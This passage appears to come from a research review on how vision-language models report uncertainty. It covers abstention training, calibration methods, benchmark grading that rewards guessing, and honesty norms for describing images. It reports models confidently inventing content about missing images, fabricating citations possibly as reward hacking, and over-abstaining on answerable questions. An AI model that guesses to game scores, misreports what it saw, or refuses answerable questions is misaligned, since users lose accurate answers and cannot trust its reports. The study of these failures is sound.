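Severe image damage lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, presumably because many of the questions do not depend on fine visual detail. A calibrated model would therefore have lowered its confidence by about one point. Training on the pairs reduced ECE by almost the same amount on clean pictures (0.024) as on badly damaged ones (0.026). Because the model was overconfident, this looks more like a general drop in confidence than a response to lost visual detail. Cui and colleagues also found that training on heavier corruption made calibration worse at every level of damage.

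Unlike the pairs, ranking forces the model to tell its good answers from its bad ones. All eight answers come from the same question and picture, so the model cannot satisfy the loss by learning which questions are hard or which pictures look poor. In this model, ranking alone raised accuracy but slightly worsened ECE, and only combining it with the pairs improved both.

Researchers can also use the contrast between a real and a missing picture without changing the model. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) train a small probe to predict whether a model's answer will be right. For questions the model answered correctly, the probe is also trained to give a higher score to the hidden state produced with the real image than to the one produced with a black rectangle. Across five models, the probe had an average ECE of 0.071 and an AUROC of 0.786, better than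 seven other methods. It was trained only on questions about everyday photographs, while the tests included medical images and financial charts. The probe doesn't change the confidence the model states in its reply, so a developer would have to show users the probe's number instead. Like the methods that train the model itself, the probe gives a single number that does not identify the source of the doubt.

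### Targets for what was seen and what was known

All of these methods infer the quality of perception from probabilities or by damaging the image. Checking what the model saw would be better. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) trains perception by rewarding the model for passing a checklist of questions about each image, whether or not its final answer is right. The size of the reward depends on how strongly the checklist answers support a pass or a fail, so results near the threshold count for less.

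That reward is meant to improve perception, not to calibrate stated confidence, but the share of correct checklist answers could serve as a target for visual confidence. For the moth on the leaf, the checklist might ask for the number of bands, their colour and the colour of the leaf. A model would get credit for seeing that the leaf is green, even though it could have guessed this. It would lose credit for firmly calling the grey bands brown, which the visual certainty score would have rewarded.

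Researchers could also train a third confidence score, for factual knowledge, with its own target. They could name the Pale Tussock in the question, ask for its range eight times in different words, and use the share of right answers as the target. If the model gave the right range twice, the target would be 0.25, regardless of how sharp the photograph was. Reasoning confidence would then cover only the inference, and a user who saw a low knowledge score would know to check a field guide.

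## Training models to abstain when they lack evidence or knowledge

A model that is 60 percent sure of a moth's geographic range can state it or decline to answer. The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is little in a pub quiz but may be a lot in a report on an invasive species.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is at least 0 and less than 1. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

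p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right then expects (p − t)/(1 − t) points from answering, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 0.8 chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, and one with a 0.7 chance expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the second model should abstain.

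*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed stating this rule in the instructions of existing tests. The paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.

The rule doesn't depend on why the model is uncertain. The blurred familiar moth and the sharp obscure one both had a 0.45 chance of a right answer, so a model should decline to identify either at t = 0.5. The model would still have to determine separately which reason to give for declining.

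### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, which is the same rule with t = 0. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way. They argue that optimising models for such scores produces models that guess.

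*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes errors only partly to grading. It also shows that a calibrated model, after pretraining on text, will get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The same may be true of the ranges of obscure moths, although a model can partly guess a moth's range from those of its relatives.

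In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how grading affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. They used 4,326 short factual questions without images. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard.

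| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's plain accuracy but raises every score that includes a penalty, even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Without the safeguard, telling the models about the penalty also improves their scores, so they can adjust how often they abstain, but they don't adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than declining every question.

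These results show what the scores reward, but not that the scores caused the models to guess. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for more direct evidence by comparing text-only models before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8 percent before post-training to 56.7 percent after. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. But the increase was not concentrated on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted the strongest incentive to fabricate, and the models may just have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

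Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a language model has to keep producing plausible text and has no internal representation of what it does or doesn't know, so only an external system can make it abstain reliably. Their system checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it never abstained wrongly.

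Their argument seems too strong. "I don't know" is also text, and they accept that a model can learn to produce it. They also deny that models have any useful internal signal, which is hard to reconcile with probes that predict a model's errors, or with Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to separate unanswerable videos from answerable ones once it was told to abstain when unsure. An external fact checker is still useful, but it would not help a model recognize that a photograph is too blurred to identify a moth.

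A more modest objection is that better incentives cannot remove every error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. The proof is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' proposal, which aims to make errors less frequent.

### How rewarding only correct answers leads to overconfidence

Reinforcement learning can make overconfidence worse when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose a model is asked where the Pale Tussock moth lives, and it answers "Europe and Asia" (the correct answer) with probability 0.6, "Africa" with 0.3 and "North America" with 0.1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is 0.6. Moving probability from the wrong answers to the correct one always raises the expected reward, so training pushes the correct answer's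 probability toward 1 and gives the model no incentive to stay uncertain.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for language models. They state that the best solution puts all the probability on one correct reply, but spreading it over several correct replies earns the same reward. Any best solution gives wrong replies zero probability. The certainty then carries over to similar questions, even ones with different answers, because a model's probabilities change smoothly with its input while the right answer can change abruptly. For example, the model might give the moth's range for a close relative that lives somewhere else, with almost the same certainty.

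One study trained Qwen3-8B on mathematical problems with a reward for correctness alone, and measured overconfidence with a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. Overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when confidence was measured from token probabilities. It fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence, probably because accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. But stated confidence became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532.

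Ma and colleagues also argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration when a model is overconfident. If right answers tend to have higher confidence, making them more likely raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. But their calculation treats accuracy as fixed, even though the training raises it. Under the same assumptions, average confidence rises by no more than accuracy does, so the gap between them doesn't widen. The conflict is therefore less fundamental than they suggest, though it may still occur in practice.

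DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) applies a reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward for calibration only to the tokens that state the model's confidence. The model answers each question eight times, and the target for its confidence in each answer combines whether that answer is correct with the share of the eight that are correct.

Averaged over five sets of mathematical problems, DCPO reached 60.8 percent accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. RLCR, which puts both goals into one reward, reached 56.5 percent with an ECE of 0.139, so most of DCPO's advantage is in accuracy. Without its separation of the two goals, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and its ECE rose to 0.258.

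The confidence reward can make a model overstate its confidence because it penalises the absolute distance from the target. If six of the eight answers are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for each right answer and 0.375 for each wrong one. A model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones minimises its average penalty by always stating 0.875, although its chance of being right is 0.75. With a squared penalty, it would state 0.75.

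DCPO trains a model's stated confidence rather than training it to abstain, but a developer could add the threshold rule so that the system declines whenever its stated confidence is below t.

### Finding the questions a model cannot answer

Developers can also train a model directly to abstain, using examples chosen to match what that model knows. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-tuning, a common method for text-only models. Researchers find the questions that the model answers wrongly, then fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to them.

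One way to find such questions is to sample several answers to each. If a model gives the right range for the Pale Tussock all eight times, the training example contains the range, but if it is right only twice for a rarer moth, the example contains a refusal. The cut-off should match the intended threshold, so a developer who wants t = 0.75 would require at least six of eight answers to be right. Eight samples give only a rough estimate. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent would get six or more right about 32 percent of the time, and training would then teach it to answer a question it should decline.

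Training a vision-language model to abstain requires an extra check, because a wrong answer about a photograph may come from failing to recognize the subject rather than from missing knowledge. If the photograph shows a moth, researchers can ask again with the moth's name in the question, as Vo and colleagues did. Without this check, a developer would label as unknown some questions that the model could answer by first naming the moth, and training on those labels would teach the model to abstain when it could have answered.

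A model can also learn the wrong cue for when to abstain. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a text-only model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When tested without that instruction, the model had zero accuracy on unanswerable questions. Vision-language models might fail the same way if their training prompts always invite them to abstain.

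### Attaching doubt to each sentence

*MMBoundary* (He, Polisetty and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to express its confidence after each sentence of its reasoning rather than to abstain. The sentences cover both what the image shows and what follows from it. A model could therefore write that it sees a Pale Tussock "with no doubts at all", then give the moth's range and add that "it might not be right". The user would then know that the model is sure of the identification but unsure of the range, which a single confidence score would not show.

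The first stage of training estimates the model's uncertainty about each sentence from its token probabilities and from a separate model's score for how well the sentence matches the image. It converts the estimate into one of five levels, each with its own stock phrases, and fine-tunes the model to add those phrases to its sentences. A reinforcement learning stage then rewards the model for sentences that agree with a reference explanation written by GPT-4o, and for confidence that fits both whether the sentence is correct and the internal estimate.

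The table compares MMBoundary with the best result of any earlier method on each measure. Sentence-level ECE compares the confidence in each sentence with whether it is correct.

| Questions | ECE | Sentence-level ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (common sense) | 0.345 → 0.316 | 0.384 → 0.304 | 78.8% → 83.5% |
| ScienceVQA | 0.386 → 0.354 | 0.462 → 0.392 | 69.4% → 70.3% |
| CulturalVQA (not used in training) | 0.375 → 0.337 | 0.437 → 0.361 | 43.5% → 44.8% |

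The improvement carries over to cultural questions, which often depend on knowledge of the world, but an ECE above 0.3 is still poor. The first stage may contribute to the poor calibration because it sets the levels by how far a sentence's uncertainty is from the average, not by how often such sentences are right. If the uncertainty values followed a bell curve, about 84 percent of sentences would get one of the two highest levels, however accurate the model was.

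The main results also combine sentences about the image with sentences of reasoning. Reporting errors separately for the two types would show whether the model assigns low confidence to the step that is wrong. The method always produces an answer, so it has no false abstention rate to weigh against these gains.

### Keeping the question and changing the picture

Researchers who want a model to abstain for lack of visual evidence can keep the question fixed and alter the image. The training method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, called TIDE, shows each question with four inputs:

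- With the correct image, the model should give the answer.
- With a blank image, it should say that the image is blank.
- With another image from the same field, such as a different chest X-ray, it should say that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.
- With an image from an unrelated field, it should say the same.

The training set has 12,000 examples, built from 3,000 questions in ten fields. An earlier stage trains the connection between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its correct image.

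The researchers applied TIDE to ten models, some several times with different random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. Before training, the models answered as if they had the right image on 45.0 to 88.2 percent of the blank and wrong images, compared with 2.9 to 18.1 percent afterwards. They stopped doing this for blank images, and the remaining failures mostly involved wrong images from the same field, where a model has to look at the details to notice the mismatch. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, the rate fell from 38.0 to 5.2 percent, and accuracy changed by no more than one point.

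False abstention was less predictable. Across four training runs of one model that differed only in their random seed, the share of correct images on which the model wrongly abstained ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 percent.

The reduction came from the altered images, not from the generic refusal examples. This suggests that a model needs examples of the specific fault it should detect, as well as practice in declining. However, TIDE covers absent and mismatched images but not blurred ones, so a model could learn to check that a photograph shows a moth and still guess the species when the moth is too blurred to identify.

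Training of this kind can also make a model less honest about gaps in its factual knowledge. Every correct image is paired with an answer, even if the model lacks the knowledge to answer the question, so the examples may teach it to answer whenever the picture fits the question. By contrast, R-tuning on sharp photographs teaches a model which subjects to avoid but gives it no practice with poor images.

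### Steering a model towards abstention

Dr. No, a steering method that Hasanov and colleagues tested on LLaVA-1.6, needs no retraining. It adjusts only three abstention features and three answering features. The adjustment is larger when the abstention features are already active, which is meant to keep the model from abstaining on answerable questions.

To find a vision-language model's features linked to abstention on image questions, researchers made 20,000 unanswerable questions by mismatching images and questions, asking about absent objects, adding false premises or removing the correct option. They used only the examples that the model already handled correctly. One feature in a late layer separated the model's abstentions from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but this feature may represent the decision to choose "Unanswerable" rather than the reason for it.

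The next table adds results for Qwen3.5-2B and compares Dr. No with the best method that rejects answers after measuring their uncertainty. Scores on the three multiple-choice sets are dual accuracy. The other scores are the harmonic mean of the accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Model and test | No change | Best rejection method | Dr. No |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, UNK-VQA | 35.2 | 37.3 | 38.7 |
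| Qwen3.5, UNK-VQA | 19.5 | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3.5, absent answer | 37.7 | 54.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.5, incompatible answers | 41.4 | 56.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5, unrelated image | 31.2 | 55.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.5, mathematics in text | 71.1 | 76.1 | 77.6 |

On the mathematical problems, correct abstention rose from 71.0 to 88.2 percent, while accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 71.3 to 69.2 percent. The unchanged model did better than the steered one on MuSiQue, a text-only set that requires combining facts from several passages.

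Steering helped only modestly on UNK-VQA. It raised LLaVA's correct abstention from 33.2 to 50.3 percent, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5 to 31.5 percent. Adding a fixed amount to the score of the "Unanswerable" option could raise the harmonic mean of the two rates to 38.0, almost as high as with steering.

Rewording that option as "The image does not provide enough information" had a similar effect. The paper reports that under this wording, steering raised the harmonic mean from 34.8 to 38.4. But the accuracies it lists give a harmonic mean of 38.4 without steering and 36.4 with it, so steering apparently lowered it.

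Random features gave no comparable improvement, so the chosen features have a specific effect. On UNK-VQA, though, that effect may be little more than a general preference for abstaining.

### Does learning one kind of doubt help with the other?

Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal controls abstention, but their experiments don't test whether one feature is involved in both perceptual and factual uncertainty. None of the visual examples pairs a clear picture of something the model recognises with a question about a fact it doesn't know. The text features come from faulty or incomplete mathematical problems, which also differ from questions where the model lacks a fact, such as a moth's range.

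Researchers could directly test whether perceptual uncertainty and gaps in knowledge share a signal in the model. They would look for a feature that becomes active when a photograph is too blurred for the model to recognise a moth, then strengthen it while asking where moths shown in sharp photographs live. If the model began to decline only when it did not know a moth's range, the two kinds of uncertainty would seem to share a signal. If it also declined when it knew the range, the feature would only make it more cautious.

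In Miyai and colleagues' tests, training on one type of faulty multiple-choice question carried over only partly to the others, and fine-tuning on CertainlyUncertain barely helped on VizWiz. Both results suggest that abstention training transfers unevenly even between different problems with the image or question. Transfer between abstaining on poor photographs and abstaining when the model lacks the relevant facts could be weaker still, but none of these experiments measured it.

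For now, it is safer to train models on perceptual uncertainty and gaps in knowledge together. The training data should include both sharp and blurred photographs of moths whose range the model can state correctly, and of moths whose range it can't. The model then couldn't succeed by refusing every question about a blurred photograph or an obscure species.

Target replies should answer what the model knows and decline only the rest. If the model recognises a moth in a sharp photograph but doesn't know its range, the best target names the moth and declines to give the range. A plain "I don't know" would train the model to withhold a correct identification. The opposite fault is to decline and then answer anyway. Under the labels that Suresh and colleagues use, such a reply can still count as a refusal, so a developer who looked only at the refusal rate would miss the guess.

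## What honesty requires of each kind of report

A developer who trains a model to decline must also decide what the model should write when it does. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both documents treat statements about uncertainty as a matter of honesty.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a standard of honesty that is close to an absolute rule and forbids even white lies. Four of its requirements bear on reports about images:

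- Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true.
- Its uncertainty should fit the evidence, and it should not convey more or less confidence than it has.
- It should not lie about itself or its reasoning.
- It should not try to create false impressions, even through technically true statements or misleading hints.

The second requirement combines two standards that can conflict. If a model has firmly learned the wrong range for the Pale Tussock, a confident reply conveys the model's confidence accurately, but the evidence does not support that confidence.

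Anthropic also doesn't want Claude's final response to contradict a completed line of reasoning. Some of the models that Pramono and colleagues tested on videos expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A Claude model that did this would break the rule even if its answer were correct.

In the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) similarly asks models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". They should express uncertainty whenever it would or should change what the user does, especially if a mistake would have serious consequences. By default, they should do this with phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

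This ranking orders the outcomes but doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. To decide whether to answer, the model still has to judge how much harm a mistake would do.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target. The Spec's rules are therefore evidence of what OpenAI wants, but only weak evidence of how its models behave.

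### What the documents leave open about images

Anthropic's section on honesty does not mention images. OpenAI gives two relevant examples. In the first, a user sends a blurry picture of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the model to say it can't quite make out the label and ask for the medication's name. It rejects both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen. In the second, glare hides the text of a printed page. OpenAI wants the model to mention the glare and ask the user to adjust the page or read it aloud, and it counts "I can't see what you're showing me" as a violation.

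These are good examples, but none of the five causes of uncertainty listed in OpenAI's general guidance covers doubt about what an image shows. The five causes are limits of knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear intentions, questions that nobody can answer definitively, and predictions about the future. Neither example requires the model to distinguish a poor photograph from its own poor reading of a good one.

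It is also unclear whether either company's rules forbid an invented description. A model that describes a chest X-ray nobody attached may not be saying anything it disbelieves, if it has beliefs at all. Anthropic's rule against false impressions concerns what Claude tries to do, so it doesn't clearly cover accidental invention. A norm for reports about images should require the reply to match the image, whatever the model intended.

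OpenAI's advice on expressing uncertainty is a guideline, the lowest of its five levels of authority. Its rule against misleading people is one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it. Asking for a single integer does not explicitly instruct a model to pretend that a missing chart is there. On this reading, GPT-5.2 broke the stronger rule when it answered questions about missing charts, even though it followed the prompt's formatting instructions.

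OpenAI revised its Model Spec on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes may close some of these gaps.

### A stated confidence as testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers judge sentences such as "I'm 95% sure" by the wrong standard. The argument has roughly five steps:

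1. Calibration suits signals that resemble measurements, such as the probabilities a network gives to its possible outputs.
2. A confidence stated in words is testimony, which is something a speaker does towards a listener.
3. Someone who testifies owes the listener reasons, and should become less confident when a defeater appears, meaning a fact that undermines those reasons.
4. A VLM's testimony resembles that of an eyewitness, so its warrant depends on what the model perceived.
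5. Listeners should therefore trust a model's stated confidence only if it is linked to reasons, responds to defeaters, and is coherent across image and text.

For example, a model might identify a moth as a Pale Tussock from the grey bands on its wings. The model should become less confident if a smudge covers the bands, but not if the smudge is only on the leaf.

The second step is the weakest, because the paper treats testimony and measurement as mutually exclusive and calls using calibration a category error. Weather forecasters testify when they announce a 70 percent chance of rain, and checking how often it then rains is still a good way to judge them. The argument gives good reason to add other standards to calibration, but not to drop it.

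The third step assumes a speaker who can have duties. A court can hold a human witness to account, but it is doubtful that anyone can do the same to a model. One way around this is to attach the duty to the statement instead of the speaker. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) does this for unhedged assertions that machines make in public, and leaves aside whether an artificial speaker knows anything. It borrows from constructive mathematics, where proving that something exists requires producing an example. By analogy, a model that asserts there is a moth in a photograph would have to mark the moth, so that anyone could dispute the claim. According to the paper, neither a reason reported alongside the output nor a statistical guarantee is enough, the latter because it does not supply the ground for a particular claim.

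### A probe with thirty images

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony* includes a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. The researchers added noise to the images, covered parts of them, challenged the model's answers in text, and pressured it without new evidence. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but its stated confidence stayed near the maximum when the images were mildly degraded. The paper concludes that the model is not yet trustworthy as a perceptual witness.

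These manipulations should affect a model's confidence differently. Noise or a covered area should lower confidence if it hides a detail that matters. A challenge should lower it if the challenge includes a good reason, but insistence alone should change nothing. A model that became less confident every time would also be unreliable, because its confidence would depend on the user's insistence as much as on the image.

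Thirty items can show that a failure occurs, but they are too few to measure its rate precisely. If confidence wrongly stayed high on 24 of the 30, for example, the 95 percent interval for the true rate would run from about 61 to 92 percent. Separate estimates for each type of image would be even less certain.

Mild degradation may also leave an image easy to classify, in which case high confidence is correct. For example, mild low light left Qwen2-VL's accuracy unchanged on the food photographs that Ferdous used. The ICML paper reports overconfidence overall, so Sonnet's confidence was too high on at least some images, but the strength of the evidence against it depends on how far accuracy fell at each level of damage. Ferdous found that Qwen2-VL's confidence was similarly flat across 1,900 answers, including those in severe low light, where the model was mostly wrong. That is much stronger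 evidence of the failure, though it comes from a far smaller model.

### Would calibrated numbers be enough?

A defender of calibration could argue that a user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know only the probability that it is right. Researchers can check that number against outcomes. A fluent but false reason is harder to check and may persuade people, so asking models for reasons could make them more misleading.

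But a user given only a confidence of 45 percent can't tell whether to take another photograph or open a field guide, as the two-factor calculation with the moth showed. Xiao and colleagues make the same complaint about single scores. The defender can answer that the model could report more numbers. For the blurred photograph of a familiar moth, it could give a 45 percent chance of being right now, 86 percent with a sharper photograph and 48 percent with a field guide. Researchers could test these forecasts by giving the model the sharper photograph or the field guide.

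This removes much of the disagreement. A reason is useful to the user mainly because it predicts what would help, and researchers can check whether that prediction is correct.

The testimony view is also right that an average can hide a failure within a conversation. Suppose a model states 80 percent confidence in every answer and is right 95 percent of the time on clear photographs and 65 percent on blurred ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is no less confident on blurred photographs. Researchers would find this failure if they measured calibration separately on clear and blurred photographs, so the fault lies in how they average the results, not in calibration as a standard.

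*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes a different standard, faithful uncertainty. A reply is faithful if the wording of each claim matches the model's own uncertainty about it. The paper measures that uncertainty by asking a question repeatedly and checking how often the answers conflict. To measure how confident the wording sounds, it has a language model estimate the probability a reader would give the claim from the language alone. If six of ten sampled answers agree that a moth lives in Europe and the other four contradict this, a flat statement that it lives in Europe is too strong.

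According to the paper, the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 means a model's wording perfectly matches its confidence and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Even 0.7 may be less impressive than it sounds. A model that always sounded half sure would score 0.75 if the score is one minus the average gap between wording and confidence, with all levels of confidence weighted equally.

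Faithfulness is closer than calibration to the everyday meaning of honesty, because a sincere speaker can be wrong. But it is not enough for a user asking about a photograph, because a model that misreads a label the same way every time can state the misreading without hedging and still be faithful.

### Can a model report why it is unsure?

The evidence that models can identify what made them uncertain is poor, so asking them for reasons may just produce plausible stories. Yang and colleagues found that replacing a model's description of an image often barely changed its confidence. In tests by Suresh and colleagues, moving an instruction changed the reasons that models gave for refusing.

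When the lower half of a medicine label is in shadow, for example, one solution is to ask the model for statements that don't require insight into its own workings.

- "The lower half is in shadow" is a claim about the image, which any sighted person can check.
- "I can't read the lower half" is a claim about ability. A researcher can test it by making the model try.
- "I can't read it because of the shadow" is a claim about a cause, and testing it takes a second photograph.

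A model can make the first two claims and add that more light might help, without committing to a cause. However, mentioning the shadow alongside the failure still suggests that the shadow caused it, and Anthropic's rule against misleading hints would apply. So the model should mention a flaw in the photograph only if it affects the detail in question, and should leave out a shadow on the bottle cap when explaining why it can't read the dose.

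### How people act on hedged answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to hedging in text. They showed 25 people difficult trivia questions about capital cities, along with the beginning of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the system or look up the answer later. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time. They relied on the system nearly 90 percent of the time both when the opening expressed certainty and when it was a plain statement with no sign of confidence or doubt.

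If the same holds for images, a user will take "the moth has grey bands" as a confident report, so leaving out any doubt about the bands misleads the user.

In a second experiment, participants played 50 rounds. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. One group received five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Its scores stayed lower in the later rounds, even though the confidence of the wording then matched the accuracy of the answers. A few confident misreadings may therefore make people worse at deciding when to rely on later answers, but each group had only 25 people and all the questions were of one type.

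People in the study could only rely on the system or look up the answer, so the study can't show how people respond to different reasons for doubt. Researchers could tell one group that a label is too blurred to read and another that the model does not know the medicine, then count how many people in each group take a new photograph. If the groups behave the same way, distinguishing the two kinds of doubt has little practical value, however accurate the model is.

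### Norms for reports about the image

A report of perceptual uncertainty should identify which part of the image is unclear, so that the user can get the missing detail. "I can read the name but not the number after it" lets the user aim the next photograph at the number, unlike "the image is unclear." OpenAI presumably rejects "I can't see what you're showing me" for this reason, since the model can see a printed page with glare on it.

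The model should not attribute its own limits to the image. "The third line is illegible" is false if a person could read it, while "I can't read the third line" is true whether the line is smudged or the model reads small print badly. After saying it can't read something, the model can also ask for a better view. For example, a moth in a sharp photograph may be so small that its markings disappear when the model compresses the image. A closer photograph or a crop would help, even though nothing is wrong with the original.

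A model should never describe something it did not see as if it had. It can still make inferences if it marks them as inferences. If a leaf's colour comes only from the model's expectations, the model can honestly write "The leaf is in shadow, but leaves like this are usually green", but not "The leaf is green". Similarly, if no photograph arrived, the model should report that it is missing and not invent one, even when a required output format calls for a description.

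Finally, the model should ask for another view only if one would help, and it should say which view it needs. Another view could show the underside of the leaf, but it wouldn't answer the question about noon yesterday. GPT-5.4 usually picked the most useful view when Zhang and colleagues asked it directly, so strong models can often identify the view they need.

### Norms for reports about facts

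When the model lacks a fact, it should first report what it recognises, then name the missing fact and suggest a likely source. In a text-only example from OpenAI, a model asked for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a string of characters that a program computes from the word, should express doubt and recommend a dedicated tool. For the word "hello", whose hash appears all over the web, it may answer from memory. The right response therefore depends on what the particular model has learned.

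A model should also make a real attempt before saying "I don't know." OpenAI counts "This question is too hard for me" as a violation when the user has asked a difficult math problem. For a question about an image, a reasonable attempt includes naming the subject and restating the question in words. If the model has a search tool, it should look the fact up.

When the model can't determine which problem it has, it should report the uncertainty and suggest the remedy most likely to work in either case. For example, giving the model a moth's name helps whether the photograph is too blurred to identify the moth or the model has never learned what the species looks like.

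Applied to the moth, the norms separate these replies:

| Situation | Acceptable reply | Unacceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | I see a pale moth but can't make out the wing markings. A steadier photo might help. | I don't know where this species lives. |
| Sharp photograph, unfamiliar species | I can see grey bands and furry forelegs, but I don't recognise the species. | The photo is too blurred. |
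| Familiar species, unknown range | This looks like a Pale Tussock. I don't know its range, but a field guide should give it. | I can't tell from this photo. |
| Question about the underside of the leaf | The photo doesn't show the underside. Could you photograph it? | There is no second moth. |
| Question about noon yesterday | Nothing in the photo shows where it was. | Please send a clearer photo. |
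| Unclear cause | I can't name this moth, and I'm not sure whether the photo or my knowledge is the problem. Do you know its name? | The lighting makes it impossible to identify. |

Researchers could test the suggested remedies by carrying them out. Suppose a model's suggested remedy is a sharper photograph, and supplying one leads to a right answer in 60 percent of cases. If supplying the name alone would have worked in 85 percent, the model is suggesting the wrong remedy.

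### Hedging, precision and the reader's time

The most obvious objection is that such norms would make models hedge constantly. A caveat on every answer, like a constant confidence of 60 percent, gives users no information about which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about photographs and 10 are wrong. If it warns about 12 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, a user who checks those 12 finds 8 errors. If it warns about all 100, the user has to check every answer to find the 10 errors, and will probably soon stop checking.

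According to OpenAI's release notes for March 2026, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. But feedback is an imperfect guide to which caveats are unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues found that people who compare replies for use in training are biased against text that expresses uncertainty, so a company that follows their preferences may remove useful warnings too. OpenAI's own rule of thumb is a better guide: the model should mention a doubt if the doubt would or should change what the user does.

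False precision is a problem for any model that gives numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people express uncertainty. Listeners tend to treat round numbers as approximate and numbers such as 52 as precise. The researchers also found calibration errors of up to 44 percent in five commercial language models, so when a model reports 52 percent, even the first digit may be wrong.

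Words like "possible" are imprecise. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, "possible" stood for probabilities from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. People also took it to mean a higher probability when it described a more serious condition, such as deafness rather than insomnia.

When a model is unsure what it sees, a short list of candidates often avoids both problems. If it says "The number is either 200 or 400," the user knows what to check. But the list has to include the correct answer, and models can be overconfident here too, as they were when Borszukovszki and colleagues asked them for ranges.

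In most replies, only one of the three steps (perception, recognition or knowledge) is doubtful, and a clause next to the affected claim is enough to report it. Reporting separately on all three steps for every claim would overburden the reader. The model can leave the other claims unqualified only if it is confident in them, because readers will treat them as certain.

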